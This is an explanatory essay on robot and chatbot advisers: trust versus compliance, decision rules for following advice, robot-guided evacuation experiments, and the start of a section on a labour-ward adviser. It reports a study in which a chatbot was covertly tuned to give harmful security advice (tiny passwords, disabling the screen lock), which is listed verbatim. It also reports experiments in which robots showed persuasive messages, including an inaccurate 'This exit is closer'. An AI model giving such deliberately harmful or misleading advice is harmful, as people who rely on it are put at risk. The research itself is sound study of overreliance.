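# Robots as advisers: when people follow machine guidance that could be dangerously wrong

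## What changes when a robot advises, and how acceptance is measured

A robot adviser recommends an action and leaves a person to carry it out. Engineers built most robots to carry out tasks that a person has chosen, such as welding a seam or fetching a box. Researchers and companies have since built robots that lead people to an exit, propose which nurse should take which patient, remind someone to take a pill, or label a target hostile. Machines without bodies, such as airliner collision-avoidance systems, satellite navigation and chatbots, also give advice, on a much larger scale. With any of these machines, people can make the mistake of following wrong advice or rejecting correct advice.

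### Orders and advice

If an operator tells a remote-controlled arm to unscrew a nut and drop it in a box, the arm may do the job badly. The operator can guard against this because they chose the job, know what a good result looks like and have a stop button.

Suppose the robot tells the operator which nut to unscrew. A stop button doesn't help, because the operator is the one turning the spanner. If the robot names the wrong nut, only the operator's judgement of the advice can prevent the damage. That judgement is often weak, because people mostly want advice about things they don't know.

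The usual way to classify a robot adviser is by a scale of ten levels of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 and that Shneiderman (2020) reproduces in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. At level one the computer gives no help. At level two it offers a complete set of options, at level three it narrows them to a few, and at level four it suggests one. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. The human's part then shrinks until level ten, where the computer decides everything and ignores the human. Levels two to four cover advice, and most robot advisers are at level four. At that level, a person who accepts the suggestion still has to carry it out, for example by walking to the exit or opening the valve, and so has more time to notice that something is wrong than at level five, where the machine acts once the person approves.

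An industrial robot that welds where it is told is hard to place on a single scale of automation, because the human decides everything and the machine does all the work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed this problem in 2000 by dividing automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and executing the action. The welding robot automates execution, while an adviser automates the choice of action and leaves people to carry it out. Shneiderman calls the one-dimensional scale "mind-limiting" and wants designers to aim for both high automation and high human control. An adviser fits that aim in principle, because the machine does the computing and the person makes the final decision, but this control is only useful if the person can tell good advice from bad.

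Robots already do something close to this on public streets. Daily Maverick's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report, describes 15 robots that the firm SUPCON Information has deployed in Hangzhou since May. Each is 1.88 metres tall, spots e-bike riders without helmets and pedestrians crossing against the signal, and issues a spoken warning. It cannot arrest anyone, so the rider decides whether to put on a helmet. SUPCON claims that the robots have issued more than 170,000 warnings and that monthly cases of helmetless riding and of vehicles crossing stop lines have fallen by over 40%. Reuters could not verify either number. Even if both are accurate, riders may be putting on helmets because of the human police rather than the robot.

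In another city, Wuhu, a humanoid robot wears a police uniform and white cap and looks much like an officer from a distance. According to Qazinform's *China deploys AI-powered humanoid robot to assist traffic police*, it uses "large-model algorithms" to identify violations and issue warnings on the spot. The costume is an example of anthropomorphism, a term for both attributing human traits to a machine and the design features that invite people to do so.

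### Trust and compliance

Understanding the evidence requires distinguishing trust from compliance. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help one reach one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, lists this definition among the most common in the field. Compliance is doing what the adviser recommends, whatever one thinks of it. Researchers can observe compliance directly, but they measure trust by asking people.

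*The Development of Overtrust*, by Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, used people's decisions not to check on a robot as a proxy for trust. The 110 participants imagined a four-week safari during which a robot fed the cat at home. Each day they chose between an exciting day trip, out of phone range, and a dull drive to a village to check that the cat had eaten. They checked less as the robot kept succeeding, and in the fourth week it failed three days in a row. The researchers acknowledged that people might also skip the check out of habit or mindlessness.

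How badly the proxy can fail shows in an experiment on security advice by Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*. They recruited 15 Windows users, none of them security professionals, and told them that they were testing a new cybersecurity chatbot. The participants had to set up a work-from-home laptop (in fact a virtual machine) in five tasks: password, firewall, antivirus, drive encryption and screen lock. For the first three tasks the chatbot ran on a language model that the researchers had tuned to give sound advice. For the last two they silently swapped in a model tuned to give harmful advice, such as:

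- choose a password of three or four characters;
- open ports 20 and 21 in the firewall;
- run two antivirus programs at once;
- leave the drive unencrypted;
- disable the screen lock.

The researchers rotated the order of the tasks so that each of the five was a bad-advice task for some participants. After every task, participants rated the chatbot's trustworthiness from one to five. The researchers compared these ratings with logs of what participants did on the machine, except for three participants whose logs were lost.

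The researchers classed participants as trusting in 34 of 42 classified tasks with the good chatbot, but in only 11 of 28 with the bad one. Yet participants followed the bad chatbot's recommendation in 16 of 30 tasks. Even if they were trusting in both unclassified tasks, they must have followed advice they distrusted in at least three cases. The researchers count four participants who gave very low ratings and did the task anyway, and five who gave low ratings and refused.

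One participant pressed the chatbot for a rationale, said the answer was unconvincing, and then made a password from the names of an acquaintance and a pet. Another, who had never configured a firewall, followed the instructions but reported "little confidence in their correctness". Several did not know what else to do. Lit and colleagues describe this as falling back on an "expert voice".

Participants tended to judge the chatbot by whether its directions through the Windows menus led to the right button, which they could check at once. One person rightly refused to disable the screen lock but still raised the trust score from two to three, apparently because the directions to the setting had been accurate. Familiarity with the subject also affected trust. Five of six people distrusted the advice to switch off the screen lock, whose danger is easy to picture, while four of six trusted the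 advice to run several antivirus programs, which is wrong but sounds like extra protection.

The sample was only fifteen people, and the setting encouraged obedience. Participants had no browser to look anything up, and the written tasks told them to configure the laptop "based on the advice" of the chatbot. One participant wrote that they trusted it because they had been told to use it. The counts also seem slightly inconsistent. The paper reports that eight people implemented all the bad advice and four implemented some, which would make at least 20 tasks rather than 16. The lower figure covers tasks that people believed they had completed, which may explain the gap. On the other hand, the study probably understates how often trust and compliance differ, because when someone gave a middling rating of three, the researchers chose between "trusted" and "distrusted" partly by looking at what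 the person then did.

The same split appears with robots. Aroyo and colleagues recount an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot behaved erratically and then made odd requests, some of which involved damaging property or leaking information. Participants rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were just as willing to do what it asked.

People can also trust an adviser highly without following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot, after talking to another person, or without advice. Participants judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups. Since human advice did not change donations either, the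 result may have more to do with donation decisions, where people have settled preferences and there is no right answer, than with machines. Still, it suggests that how highly people rate an adviser may not predict what they will do.

Acceptance can also be partial, so for numerical judgements researchers often measure how far a person moves towards the advice. In *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti, 2021), 75 people estimated the lengths of visual stimuli, saw a partner's estimate, and could then settle anywhere between the two. If someone first marks 10 centimetres, sees 14 and settles on 12, the advice has moved them half the distance. A third of the participants believed that their partner was another person, a third that it was a humanoid robot called iCub, and a third that it was a computer, but one algorithm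 produced all the partners' estimates. People moved most towards the "robot", especially in the early rounds, and the difference shrank as they saw more of the partner's answers. Nobody learned how accurate anyone was, so the extra weight came from what people already believed about robots. Meeting iCub beforehand may have added to the effect, since the other groups met no partner.

### Four outcomes

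Moving towards an adviser's answer is only good if the adviser is right, and none of the measures so far depends on whether the advice is right. Advice is either right or wrong, and a person either accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes. Appropriate reliance is accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance; some papers call these Type I and Type II errors.

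These terms refer to behaviour. Overtrust is an attitude, that of trusting a machine more than its reliability warrants. A person can overrely on a machine without overtrusting it, as the participant who configured the firewall with little confidence did. Someone who thinks a satellite navigation device is infallible overtrusts it even on a day when every turn is correct.

Suppose an adviser makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them right. The table compares a fairly discerning person with one who accepts everything and one who accepts 82 recommendations at random (the last row gives rounded averages).

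| Person | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% of right advice, rejects 90% of wrong | 81 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Accepts 82 at random | 74 | 16 | 8 | 2 |

The first two people make ten errors each, but the discerning person makes one dangerous acceptance and nine needless rejections, while the other makes ten dangerous acceptances. If a dangerous acceptance does $k$ times as much harm as a needless rejection, the discerning person's errors do $9+k$ units of harm and the other's do $10k$, so discernment is better whenever $k$ is above 1. If needless rejections do more harm, as when a warning system is nearly always right and ignoring it kills people, accepting everything is the better policy.

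The table includes the random accepter to show why the compliance rate is not enough. The discerning person also accepts 82 recommendations (81 right and 1 wrong), so an experimenter who recorded only the compliance rate could not tell the two apart, although the discerning person makes ten errors and the random accepter about 24. A single accuracy figure for the machine is also not enough. SUPCON says its traffic robots recognise violations with more than 95% accuracy, but that figure does not show how many of the 170,000 warnings went to people who had done nothing wrong.

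An experiment in which all the advice is wrong can reveal only overreliance, and participants who reject everything will appear to have good judgment. The chatbot study also included good advice and found some underreliance. One participant was correctly told that the default firewall settings were sufficient, but found the answer unhelpful because it didn't explain how to set anything up. Another said they would encrypt the drive only if their employer directly told them to, though the chatbot's advice to encrypt was sound. Distinguishing overreliance from underreliance matters most when evaluating remedies. If a warning label makes people reject more good advice as well as more bad advice, it has made them more reluctant to follow advice without making them better at judging it.

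### When to follow an adviser who disagrees

Advice that matches what a person was going to do anyway changes nothing, so the interesting case is disagreement. Suppose that there are two options, exactly one of them right. The person picks the right one with probability $p$ and the adviser, independently, with probability $q$. They disagree in two situations. Either the adviser is right and the person wrong, which has probability $q(1-p)$, or the person is right and the adviser wrong, which has probability $p(1-q)$. Given that they disagree, the adviser is therefore right with probability

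$$\frac{q(1-p)}{q(1-p)+p(1-q)}.$$

This exceeds one half exactly when $q(1-p)>p(1-q)$, which simplifies to $q>p$. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a person should follow the adviser when it is right more often than they are.

People can underrate a good adviser if they judge it by the cases where they disagree with it. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and an adviser 90%, on yes-or-no questions and with independent errors. They disagree in 26% of cases, and the adviser is right in only about 69% of those (0.18 out of 0.26). The person will find it wrong in nearly a third of their disagreements and could easily conclude that it is not much good. Most of the adviser's correct answers come when the two agree, and people tend to forget those cases.

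The bare rule does not require the person's and the robot's errors to be independent, which matters because both may be looking through the same smoke. However much their errors overlap, the chance that only the adviser is right minus the chance that only the person is right equals $q-p$. Shared errors do make agreement weaker evidence. In the example, when the person and adviser agree, they are right 97% of the time if their errors are independent. If they tend to make mistakes on the same cases, so that both are right in 76% of all cases rather than 72%, that figure falls to 93%.

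Costs are rarely equal, though. Write $F$ for the cost of following the adviser when it is wrong and $R$ for the cost of refusing when it is right. Returning to independent errors, following is the better bet when $q(1-p)R>p(1-q)F$, or

$$\frac{q}{1-q}>\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{F}{R}.$$

A person who is right 80% of the time has odds $p/(1-p)$ of 4. If wrongly following is ten times as bad as wrongly refusing, the adviser's odds must exceed 40, which means being right more than 97.6% of the time, so the person should overrule the 90% adviser. If wrongly refusing is twice as bad as wrongly following, the adviser's odds need only exceed 2, so the person should give way to an adviser that is right just over two-thirds of the time, even though their own record is better.

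People can often check the advice instead of simply following or rejecting it. In the example where both kinds of mistake are equally bad, following the adviser in a disagreement is still wrong 31% of the time, so a check that settles the matter is worth making whenever its downside is less than 31% as bad as a mistake. There may be no time to check in a building filling with smoke.

The weakness of this analysis is that people seldom know $p$ or $q$. Zonca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people overestimated their own abilities and gave other people's opinions too little weight, which would make them more likely to underrely on advice. Their own participants gave identical answers more weight when they thought a robot had produced them, so mistaken beliefs about $q$ can also lead to overreliance. Both numbers are also averages, while the decision concerns one case. A nurse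 who has just seen that a room is occupied should disregard the robot's average accuracy when it proposes that room.

Some of the people who obeyed the bad chatbot therefore look less foolish. Someone who knows nothing about firewall ports has a $p$ near one half, and the chatbot had just helped them through three tasks, so under the equal-cost rule they should have followed it. But the rule leaves out that wrongly keeping the default settings was safer than following bad advice, and that in an ordinary office they could have asked somebody.

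### Do people shun machine advice or prefer it?

Two well-known findings in psychology appear to conflict. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes an influential 2015 paper on "algorithm aversion", which found that people forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a human's, and so avoid the algorithm after seeing it err. A 2019 paper on "algorithm appreciation" found that people preferred algorithmic advice to human advice.

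Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to reconcile the two with a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier results. It covered 163 studies and, according to National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No*, more than 80,000 participants. They propose that people prefer a machine when they think it is more capable than a human at making the decision and see no need to be treated as individuals. When either condition fails, people prefer the human, by about half a standard deviation on average. The preference for machines was stronger for tangible robots than for intangible algorithms, which suggests that embodiment, or having a physical body, makes a difference. It was also stronger when measured by what people said than by what they did.

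In a slightly later meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) are more sceptical of the aversion findings. They propose that consumers' resistance to AI depends heavily on context, is changing fast, and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. If they are right, a result from 2015 is a poor guide to how people treat a machine now.

Neither general finding is enough to predict what a person will do in front of a particular robot. The 2015 result suggests that people will abandon a robot after watching it blunder, yet in staged building evacuations many people who had seen the robot do so followed it anyway. A preference for or against machines concerns the source of the advice, but appropriate reliance depends on whether the advice is right, which most of these comparisons did not measure.

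## A robot that guides people out of a building in an emergency

An exit sign keeps pointing the same way even when fire has blocked the exit. A mobile robot could direct people elsewhere as the fire spread. Several groups of engineers have built or simulated such robots and tested them on people. In one famous test, people followed an emergency robot that they had just watched get lost. Other tests, mostly on screens, gave quite different results. The people who followed the robot were also not obviously making a mistake.

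### What a guide robot would do

Alan Wagner, a Penn State roboticist who has worked on most of these experiments, argues for guide robots in a 2021 review, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*. People in emergencies sometimes get bad directions, and some never start moving. During the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, loudspeaker announcements told evacuees to return to their desks. After the 1993 bombing of the same buildings, some people were still at their desks six hours into the evacuation.

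People who do leave a building in an emergency tend to go out by the door they came in. Wagner's lecture slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, link crowding at choke points to the Station nightclub fire of 2003, in which 100 people died. A robot could send some of the crowd to a quieter exit, or approach someone still sitting at a desk and tell them to leave. Wagner's review cites earlier work by his colleagues in which directing even a small share of evacuees greatly improved survival.

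The simplest design he describes is a robot that drives to a fixed junction when the alarm sounds and points the way like a traffic officer. It may be unable to answer questions and can't do much if the situation changes, but it is the closest to practical use.

A chain of robots can cover a longer route. A robot outside a classroom might point pupils to a second one where two hallways cross, which points them to a third near the door. No robot has to climb stairs or keep pace with anyone. But people may not be able to see the next robot, and if the best exit changes while they are walking, a robot may have to send them back the way they came.

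A robot can lead people all the way to an exit, which Wagner calls shepherding. Such a robot can slow down for someone who walks with difficulty and explain a change of route, but it also has to avoid obstacles, move quickly, and detect whether anyone is still following. In 2021 Wagner knew of no shepherding robot outside simulations. Guide robots of any design will typically need a current map of the building. With an old map, a robot could lead people to an exit that no longer exists, so Wagner wants guide robots tested every year, like other emergency equipment.

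### The Georgia Tech experiment

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li, Wagner and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested whether people would still follow a physical guide robot in an emergency after watching it make mistakes.

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes 42 volunteers, most of them college students, who did not know the real purpose of the study. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers told them they would follow a robot to a conference room, read an article and take a comprehension test. The researchers also said they were testing how well the robot could guide people to a room. Each volunteer received $10.

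A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which was brightly coloured and had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. In the main study, it led 13 of the 26 participants efficiently to the conference room. With the other 13, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one.

Participants then filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article with the door closed. Meanwhile, the researchers used artificial smoke to fill the hallway the participants had come through, and this set off a smoke alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which now had red lights on and was pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. They could instead leave through the doorway they had used to come in, which had exit signs.

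All 26 people followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it fail. Paul Robinette, who ran the study for his doctorate, had expected those 13 not to follow it. Thirteen people is a small group, but the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 13 is about 75%, so a large majority of similar people would probably have done the same.

"All" may mean everyone who left the room. Ubergizmo (2016), a technology site, reported that 30 people took part, the researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons, and two more stayed in the conference room. If so, those two neither followed the robot nor chose a different exit. Many people stay where they are when a fire alarm sounds, which is one of the problems guide robots are supposed to solve.

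The researchers then tried to find a failure bad enough to stop people from following the robot. In two variants with five people each, the robot broke down more seriously. For several participants, it stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and a researcher told them it was broken. In another variant, with six people, the robot wrongly pointed participants to a dark room with furniture blocking the way during the emergency itself.

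Computerworld reported that five people who had seen the robot break down still followed it, and that two followed its directions towards the dark room. It also wrongly reported that all 26 people in the main study had seen the robot err, when only half had. Robinette told R&D World that, of all 42 people, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left by the marked exit. According to the paper's abstract, most people in the dark-room variant did not leave the way they had come. The rest of the table can be worked out from these figures.

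| What the robot did | People | Followed it | Waited beside it | Took the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Led efficiently to the room | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Took a roundabout route to the room | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Broke down earlier (two variants) | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Pointed to a dark, blocked room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A researcher's statement that the robot was broken had little effect once the robot lit up and pointed somewhere. The only thing the researchers found that stopped people from following it was an obvious error by the robot during the emergency.

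### On a screen, people abandoned the robot

The result surprised the researchers partly because their own simulations had suggested the opposite. In an early computer simulation, described in *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, Robinette and Howard had 15 male students escape from a burning shopping mall seven times, six of them with a robot that pointed to one of three exits. Five students followed the robot every time, and the others followed it at least twice. Four said they lost trust in the robot when it passed a clearly marked exit and headed for one further away. The robot in the Georgia Tech corridor also directed people away from a marked exit, but all 26 people in the main study followed it.

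A later simulation, also run before the physical experiment, had much the same design. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Participants followed a simulated robot through an office to a meeting room, either directly or after looping through another room. They then got a message that a fire alarm had gone off and that they would not survive unless they got out quickly. They had 30 seconds. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about as far away.

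Of the 56 people whose robot had taken the direct route, 71% followed it in the emergency, compared with 24% of the 58 whose robot had made the detour. Almost everyone in the first group said the robot had guided them to the room well, compared with 36% in the second. So people in the on-screen experiment noticed the robot's mistake and were less likely to follow it afterwards.

The size of this effect depends on what else people can do. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner ran a simulation with 480 participants, who could see neither exit when the emergency began. They varied whether the robot had made an earlier mistake, whether one robot led participants or several passed them from one to the next, and whether a crowd of animated people ran in the opposite direction. The table shows the share of participants who followed the robot.

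| Situation | One robot leads the way | Robots hand people on |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, opposing crowd | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, opposing crowd | 12% | 3% |

When the robot led the way and there was no crowd, the earlier mistake reduced the share of people who followed it by only 15 percentage points, compared with 47 in the simulation with the exit sign. This may be because people who had lost faith in the robot no longer had a sign to follow. The same mistake had a much larger effect when there was a crowd to follow instead. Following the crowd can be reasonable, since other people may have seen something the robot hasn't detected.

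The influence of other people may also help to explain why few evacuees followed a robot in a physical trial. In work published in 2015, Boukas and colleagues modelled crowd movement on a computer and then had a real robot guide people in a mock evacuation. According to Wagner's review, the robot shortened evacuation times but influenced only about 12% of evacuees to follow it. That may be enough for a robot meant to relieve a crowded exit, because if everyone obeyed it, the crush would move to the other exit.

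The largest physical study, *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), had a very different result. The researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning while people were taking part in a robot experiment at Penn State. The robot then offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. The researchers tested 112 people, alone and in groups, and report that 95.28% followed the robot. That matches 101 of 106 people, so the researchers may have left out a few participants.

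That study also casts doubt on what the simulations imply about design. It compared two approaches, and people got out faster with the one that used several robots. Hardly anyone failed to follow under either approach. If each robot was passing people on to the next, the simulation had made that method look much worse than it is, because only 27% of people followed on screen even under the best conditions. However, the researchers' summary mentions no earlier mistakes by the robots, so we can't tell from the 95% figure whether people forgive a robot that errs.

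The online studies and the Georgia Tech corridor experiment differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters. The corridor experiment had a physical robot, real smoke, students, and researchers nearby. The online studies may have included some students but had none of the rest. The Georgia Tech team suggested that the robot became an "authority figure" under the time pressure of an emergency. Time pressure alone can't explain the difference, because people in the online office had a visible 30-second countdown and most of them abandoned the robot that had erred.

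### Was it overtrust?

The main study in the 2016 paper doesn't establish that people overtrusted the robot, although the paper's title says they did. The exit at the back of the building was real, so the 26 people who followed the robot were accepting advice that would have got them out, and none of them overrelied in terms of the four outcomes.

Following the robot was a fairly sensible decision, not just a lucky one, given what participants could see. They had come in through the hallway that was now full of smoke, and the robot was pointing them to another way out. If the robot was right, following it would keep them away from the smoke, and if there was no exit at the back, they would have lost some time. The rule for disagreements in the previous section assumed that exactly one of the two options was right, but here both exits worked.

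It is also unclear how much the robot's earlier mistake should have counted against it. Readers of the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) objected that finding a meeting room and guiding people out of a fire are different functions. Someone might reasonably suppose that the makers of an "Emergency Guide Robot" had taken more care over the emergency exits than over the conference rooms. The researchers considered the two tasks related, and it worried them that participants still believed in the robot's stated purpose after seeing it fail at one of them. They have a point, since a robot that enters the wrong room may be unable to locate itself, which would make it a poor guide to an exit too.

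The dark-room variant is much better evidence of overreliance, because the robot was wrong and participants could see signs of a problem. Two of the six went towards the dark room. Two others waited beside the robot with an alarm sounding and smoke in the corridor, which could be just as dangerous in a real fire. But the finding that people will follow a robot into danger depends on a handful of participants. With two followers out of six, the 95% confidence interval for the share of people who would follow is about 4% to 78%.

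Participants may also have followed the robot for reasons other than trust. The researchers suggested that they may have sensed they were in no real danger, been polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Some of Schneier's readers made a similar point, that the robot was standing in for the experimenter. Participants had agreed to follow this robot and knew that the researchers were interested in its guidance. When it lit up in the corridor, they might have taken this as the next part of the task.

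Wagner's slides contain mixed evidence on whether participants believed the emergency was real. They gave it low scores for realism, but their reported confusion changed noticeably, and they said they trusted the robot. Few had noticed the exit sign, because they were concentrating on the robot. This suggests that many never weighed the robot's exit against the marked one. People may obey a robot with red lights and moving arms mainly because it gets their attention.

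Obedience to the experimenter doesn't explain everything. In the breakdown variants a researcher told participants that the robot was broken, and nine out of ten people in those variants followed the robot anyway. In the dark-room variant the experimenters were just as present as before, but only two out of six followed. So participants were paying some attention to whether the advice made sense. (The two who waited do look like people waiting for an experimenter.)

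Wagner also points to an experiment by Booth and colleagues (2017), whose participants did not know they were being studied. A robot asked students to let it through a secure door, shortly after they had received security warnings. When the robot had an excuse for coming in, 80% opened the door. In interviews afterwards, 15 people said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in. This shows that people also comply with robots outside the laboratory, but not that they would follow one in a fire, since opening a door to be helpful is a different decision from choosing an escape route.

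In a talk that appears in the University of Notre Dame's *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024), Wagner still held that people tend to overtrust robots and rely on them when they should not. The evidence supports the narrower claim that people usually comply with a physical robot in a staged emergency, and that an earlier mistake by the robot does little to stop them. It is still unclear whether they comply because they think the robot is reliable.

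### Staging a believable fire

To settle this question, researchers would need participants who believe they are in danger. Wagner argues that findings from calm laboratories may not apply to emergencies, because fear changes how people make decisions, and people feel fear only if they believe the threat is real. But a convincing fake fire could make someone panic and get hurt, while an unconvincing one is safer but makes the results hard to interpret. Committees that review research on human subjects also have to approve a convincing fake fire. At Georgia Tech, the campus Fire Safety Office supported the experiment.

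The experiments are also difficult to keep secret. Participants can't know the true purpose in advance, and word spreads at a university, so Wagner recommends running such experiments over only a few days and nights if possible. This limits the number of participants, which is one reason the variants at Georgia Tech were so small.

The presence of other people may be more important to reproduce than fear, though. Nayyar and Wagner cite research on real evacuations in which panic was rare and people tended to form groups and leave calmly together. An experiment in which one person meets one robot in an empty corridor leaves out the influence of other people, which was strong in the simulation with a crowd.

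Virtual reality may offer a compromise. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which participants wear a headset and special shoes that let them walk through virtual buildings. They meet a physical robot in the laboratory, then see virtual copies of the robot and the room. The virtual robot gives them a tour, makes two obvious navigation errors, and takes them to a kiosk to answer questions. Then either a fire fills the building with smoke or a gunman enters. Simulated bystanders collapse or run around screaming, while the robot guides participants away from clearly marked exits.

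The design addresses one objection to the 2016 study. Before the emergency, the robot tells participants that they may leave by any exit and has them lead it out of a building by one they choose, so anyone who follows it later has already practised leaving without its guidance. In the shooting scenario, the robot also makes a dangerous error. After hiding in a room with the participant, it leads them out and then turns back towards the place where the gunman left the building.

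The team planned to measure eye movements and grip strength to help show whether people notice the exit signs and how frightened they are. It also planned to compare a plain guide robot with RoboThespian, which looks much more human, and to run the experiment on two campuses. When Wagner and colleagues described the system, they had no results, but they predicted that people would tend to follow even an unreliable robot. The work has continued. Robinette (2025), in *Evacuation Robotics*, announced a seminar by Wagner on experiments with emergencies "ranging from fires to active shooting incidents".

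### Apologies, promises and explanations

Most attempts to change people's behaviour have aimed to make them follow a robot again after it has made a mistake. The online office study by Robinette, Howard and Wagner compared messages shown in a speech bubble above the robot after it had taken the roundabout route. As soon as they reached the meeting room, some participants saw either an apology for the delay or a promise to be a better guide "next time". Others saw a message during the emergency, when they had to choose an exit. This was an apology, a promise to be a better guide "this time", or the words "This exit is closer".

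When shown during the emergency, all three messages made people about as likely to follow the robot as one that had never erred. The early apology and early promise did not significantly increase following, and neither did an empty speech bubble shown during the emergency. The speech bubble result suggests that the late messages did more than draw attention to the robot. The researchers conjecture that a promise about "next time" has little effect because there may be no next time.

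Each group that saw a message had only 25 to 41 people. The late promise worked significantly better than the early one, but the difference between the late and early apologies could have been due to chance. Nayyar and Wagner therefore repeated the comparison in *When Should a Robot Apologize?* (2018). This time, 7 of 31 people (23%) followed the robot after an early message, and 23 of 33 (70%) followed it after a late one.

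The researchers also tried to find out why timing matters. When the late message disappeared after five seconds, 68% of people still followed the robot, but only 53% did when it disappeared after three. The researchers infer that people need to read the message and take it in. They then shortened the survey between the mistake and the emergency, to see whether people were forgetting the mistake or the apology. The share who followed the robot rose by 11 percentage points after an early message and fell by 11 after a late one. Both changes fit the idea that memories fade, but neither was statistically significant.

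In a fourth test, people were asked to leave the building without an emergency. The effect of timing largely disappeared, and 42% of people followed the robot after an early message, compared with 50% after a late one. Nayyar and Wagner describe this as random choice, but a figure near 50% could also mean that half the people had reasons to follow and half had reasons not to. The test also counts against the idea that a sense of emergency always makes people obey robots. After an early apology, fewer people followed the robot with the emergency (23%) than without it (42%), though the difference could be due to chance.

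The way the researchers selected their data may exaggerate the effect of timing. At the end they asked participants which message the robot had shown, and excluded those who got it wrong. In the 2018 study this removed 234 of 558 people. Everyone in the early group saw the message before choosing an exit. In the late group, people who followed the robot could keep the message in view all the way, while those who turned towards the exit sign straight away had less time to read it. The exclusions could therefore have removed more people who didn't follow the robot from the late group than from the early one. The high rate with the five-second message suggests that the exclusions don't fully explain the effect, but a comparison that included everyone would be more convincing. It would also be closer to a real fire, where many people won't read what a robot displays.

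A larger problem is that these messages change whether people follow the robot without making it more reliable. Someone who has watched a robot get lost has some evidence that it is unreliable, and an apology gives them no reason to think it has improved. The message "This exit is closer" was also inaccurate, since the robot's exit and the marked one were about equally far away, but participants didn't check. This did no harm in the simulation because the robot's exit was real, but there is no obvious reason the same messages would work less well if the robot were pointing to a dead end.

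Explanations could work better if they were true and specific. Wagner's slides list messages from later work on trust repair. In one, the robot blames its mistake on a camera it has since fixed, and in another, on a wrong map it has since replaced. Unlike an apology, these messages would give people a reason to expect better guidance, if the problem had really been fixed. In a third message, the robot says that the other exit is blocked. This would help people choose an exit, but they could hardly check it without walking into the smoke.

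Getting people to follow a robot is still worthwhile when the robot is right and they hesitate. Hu, Ryu and colleagues (2023), in *Nudging or Waiting?*, studied people who delay an evacuation to collect their belongings. Twenty participants had three minutes to escape a smoky virtual school. They earned money for items they picked up on the way, but lost it all if they failed to get out. One robot kept moving towards the exit and came back only when it lost sight of the person, while the other stayed close and waited until the person asked to leave. In the first round, the robot that kept moving was more effective, and people preferred it. The difference disappeared in the second round, when participants knew what to expect. Pressure from a robot therefore seems most useful for people who don't know the building or the procedure, but they are also the least able to notice if it is leading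 them the wrong way.

Researchers have much less to offer on the opposite problem, stopping people from following a robot that is wrong. Robinette, Li and colleagues concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. In the versions of their experiment where the robot broke down, nearly everyone who saw this still followed it a few minutes later, which suggests that an earlier warning won't be enough. A warning on the robot while people are choosing an exit might work better, since apologies and promises worked at that moment. Neither the Georgia Tech experiment nor the apology simulations tested this.

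Wagner's design principles do little to encourage people to judge the advice for themselves. He says that a guide robot should be authoritative because evacuees might otherwise ignore it, but an authoritative manner will make them more likely to follow wrong directions as well as right ones. As a safeguard, he relies on a "do no harm" principle, under which developers should not deploy a guide robot until they have shown that it will not lead people into danger or slow them down. Taken literally, this would rule out a robot that saved many people and occasionally misled one. But if nearly everyone does what the robot indicates, as in the Penn State study, evacuees will not correct its mistakes, so developers have to prevent them beforehand.

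## A robot that advises nurses and doctors on a labour ward

The evacuees who all followed a robot hardly knew the building and couldn't see where its exit led. Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Robotic Assistance in Coordination of Patient Care*, tested a robot adviser on nurses and doctors, who were in nearly the opposite position. The robot advised them on running a ward like their own, and they could check much of its advice on the screen in front of them. They accepted about 90% of its good advice and rejected almost as large a share of its bad advice.

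### The resource nurse's job

On a labour ward, the resource nurse assigns each patient a room and a nurse. The resource nurse also assigns technicians to operations, calls in extra staff, and may delay or cancel planned inductions and caesareans if the ward is too busy.

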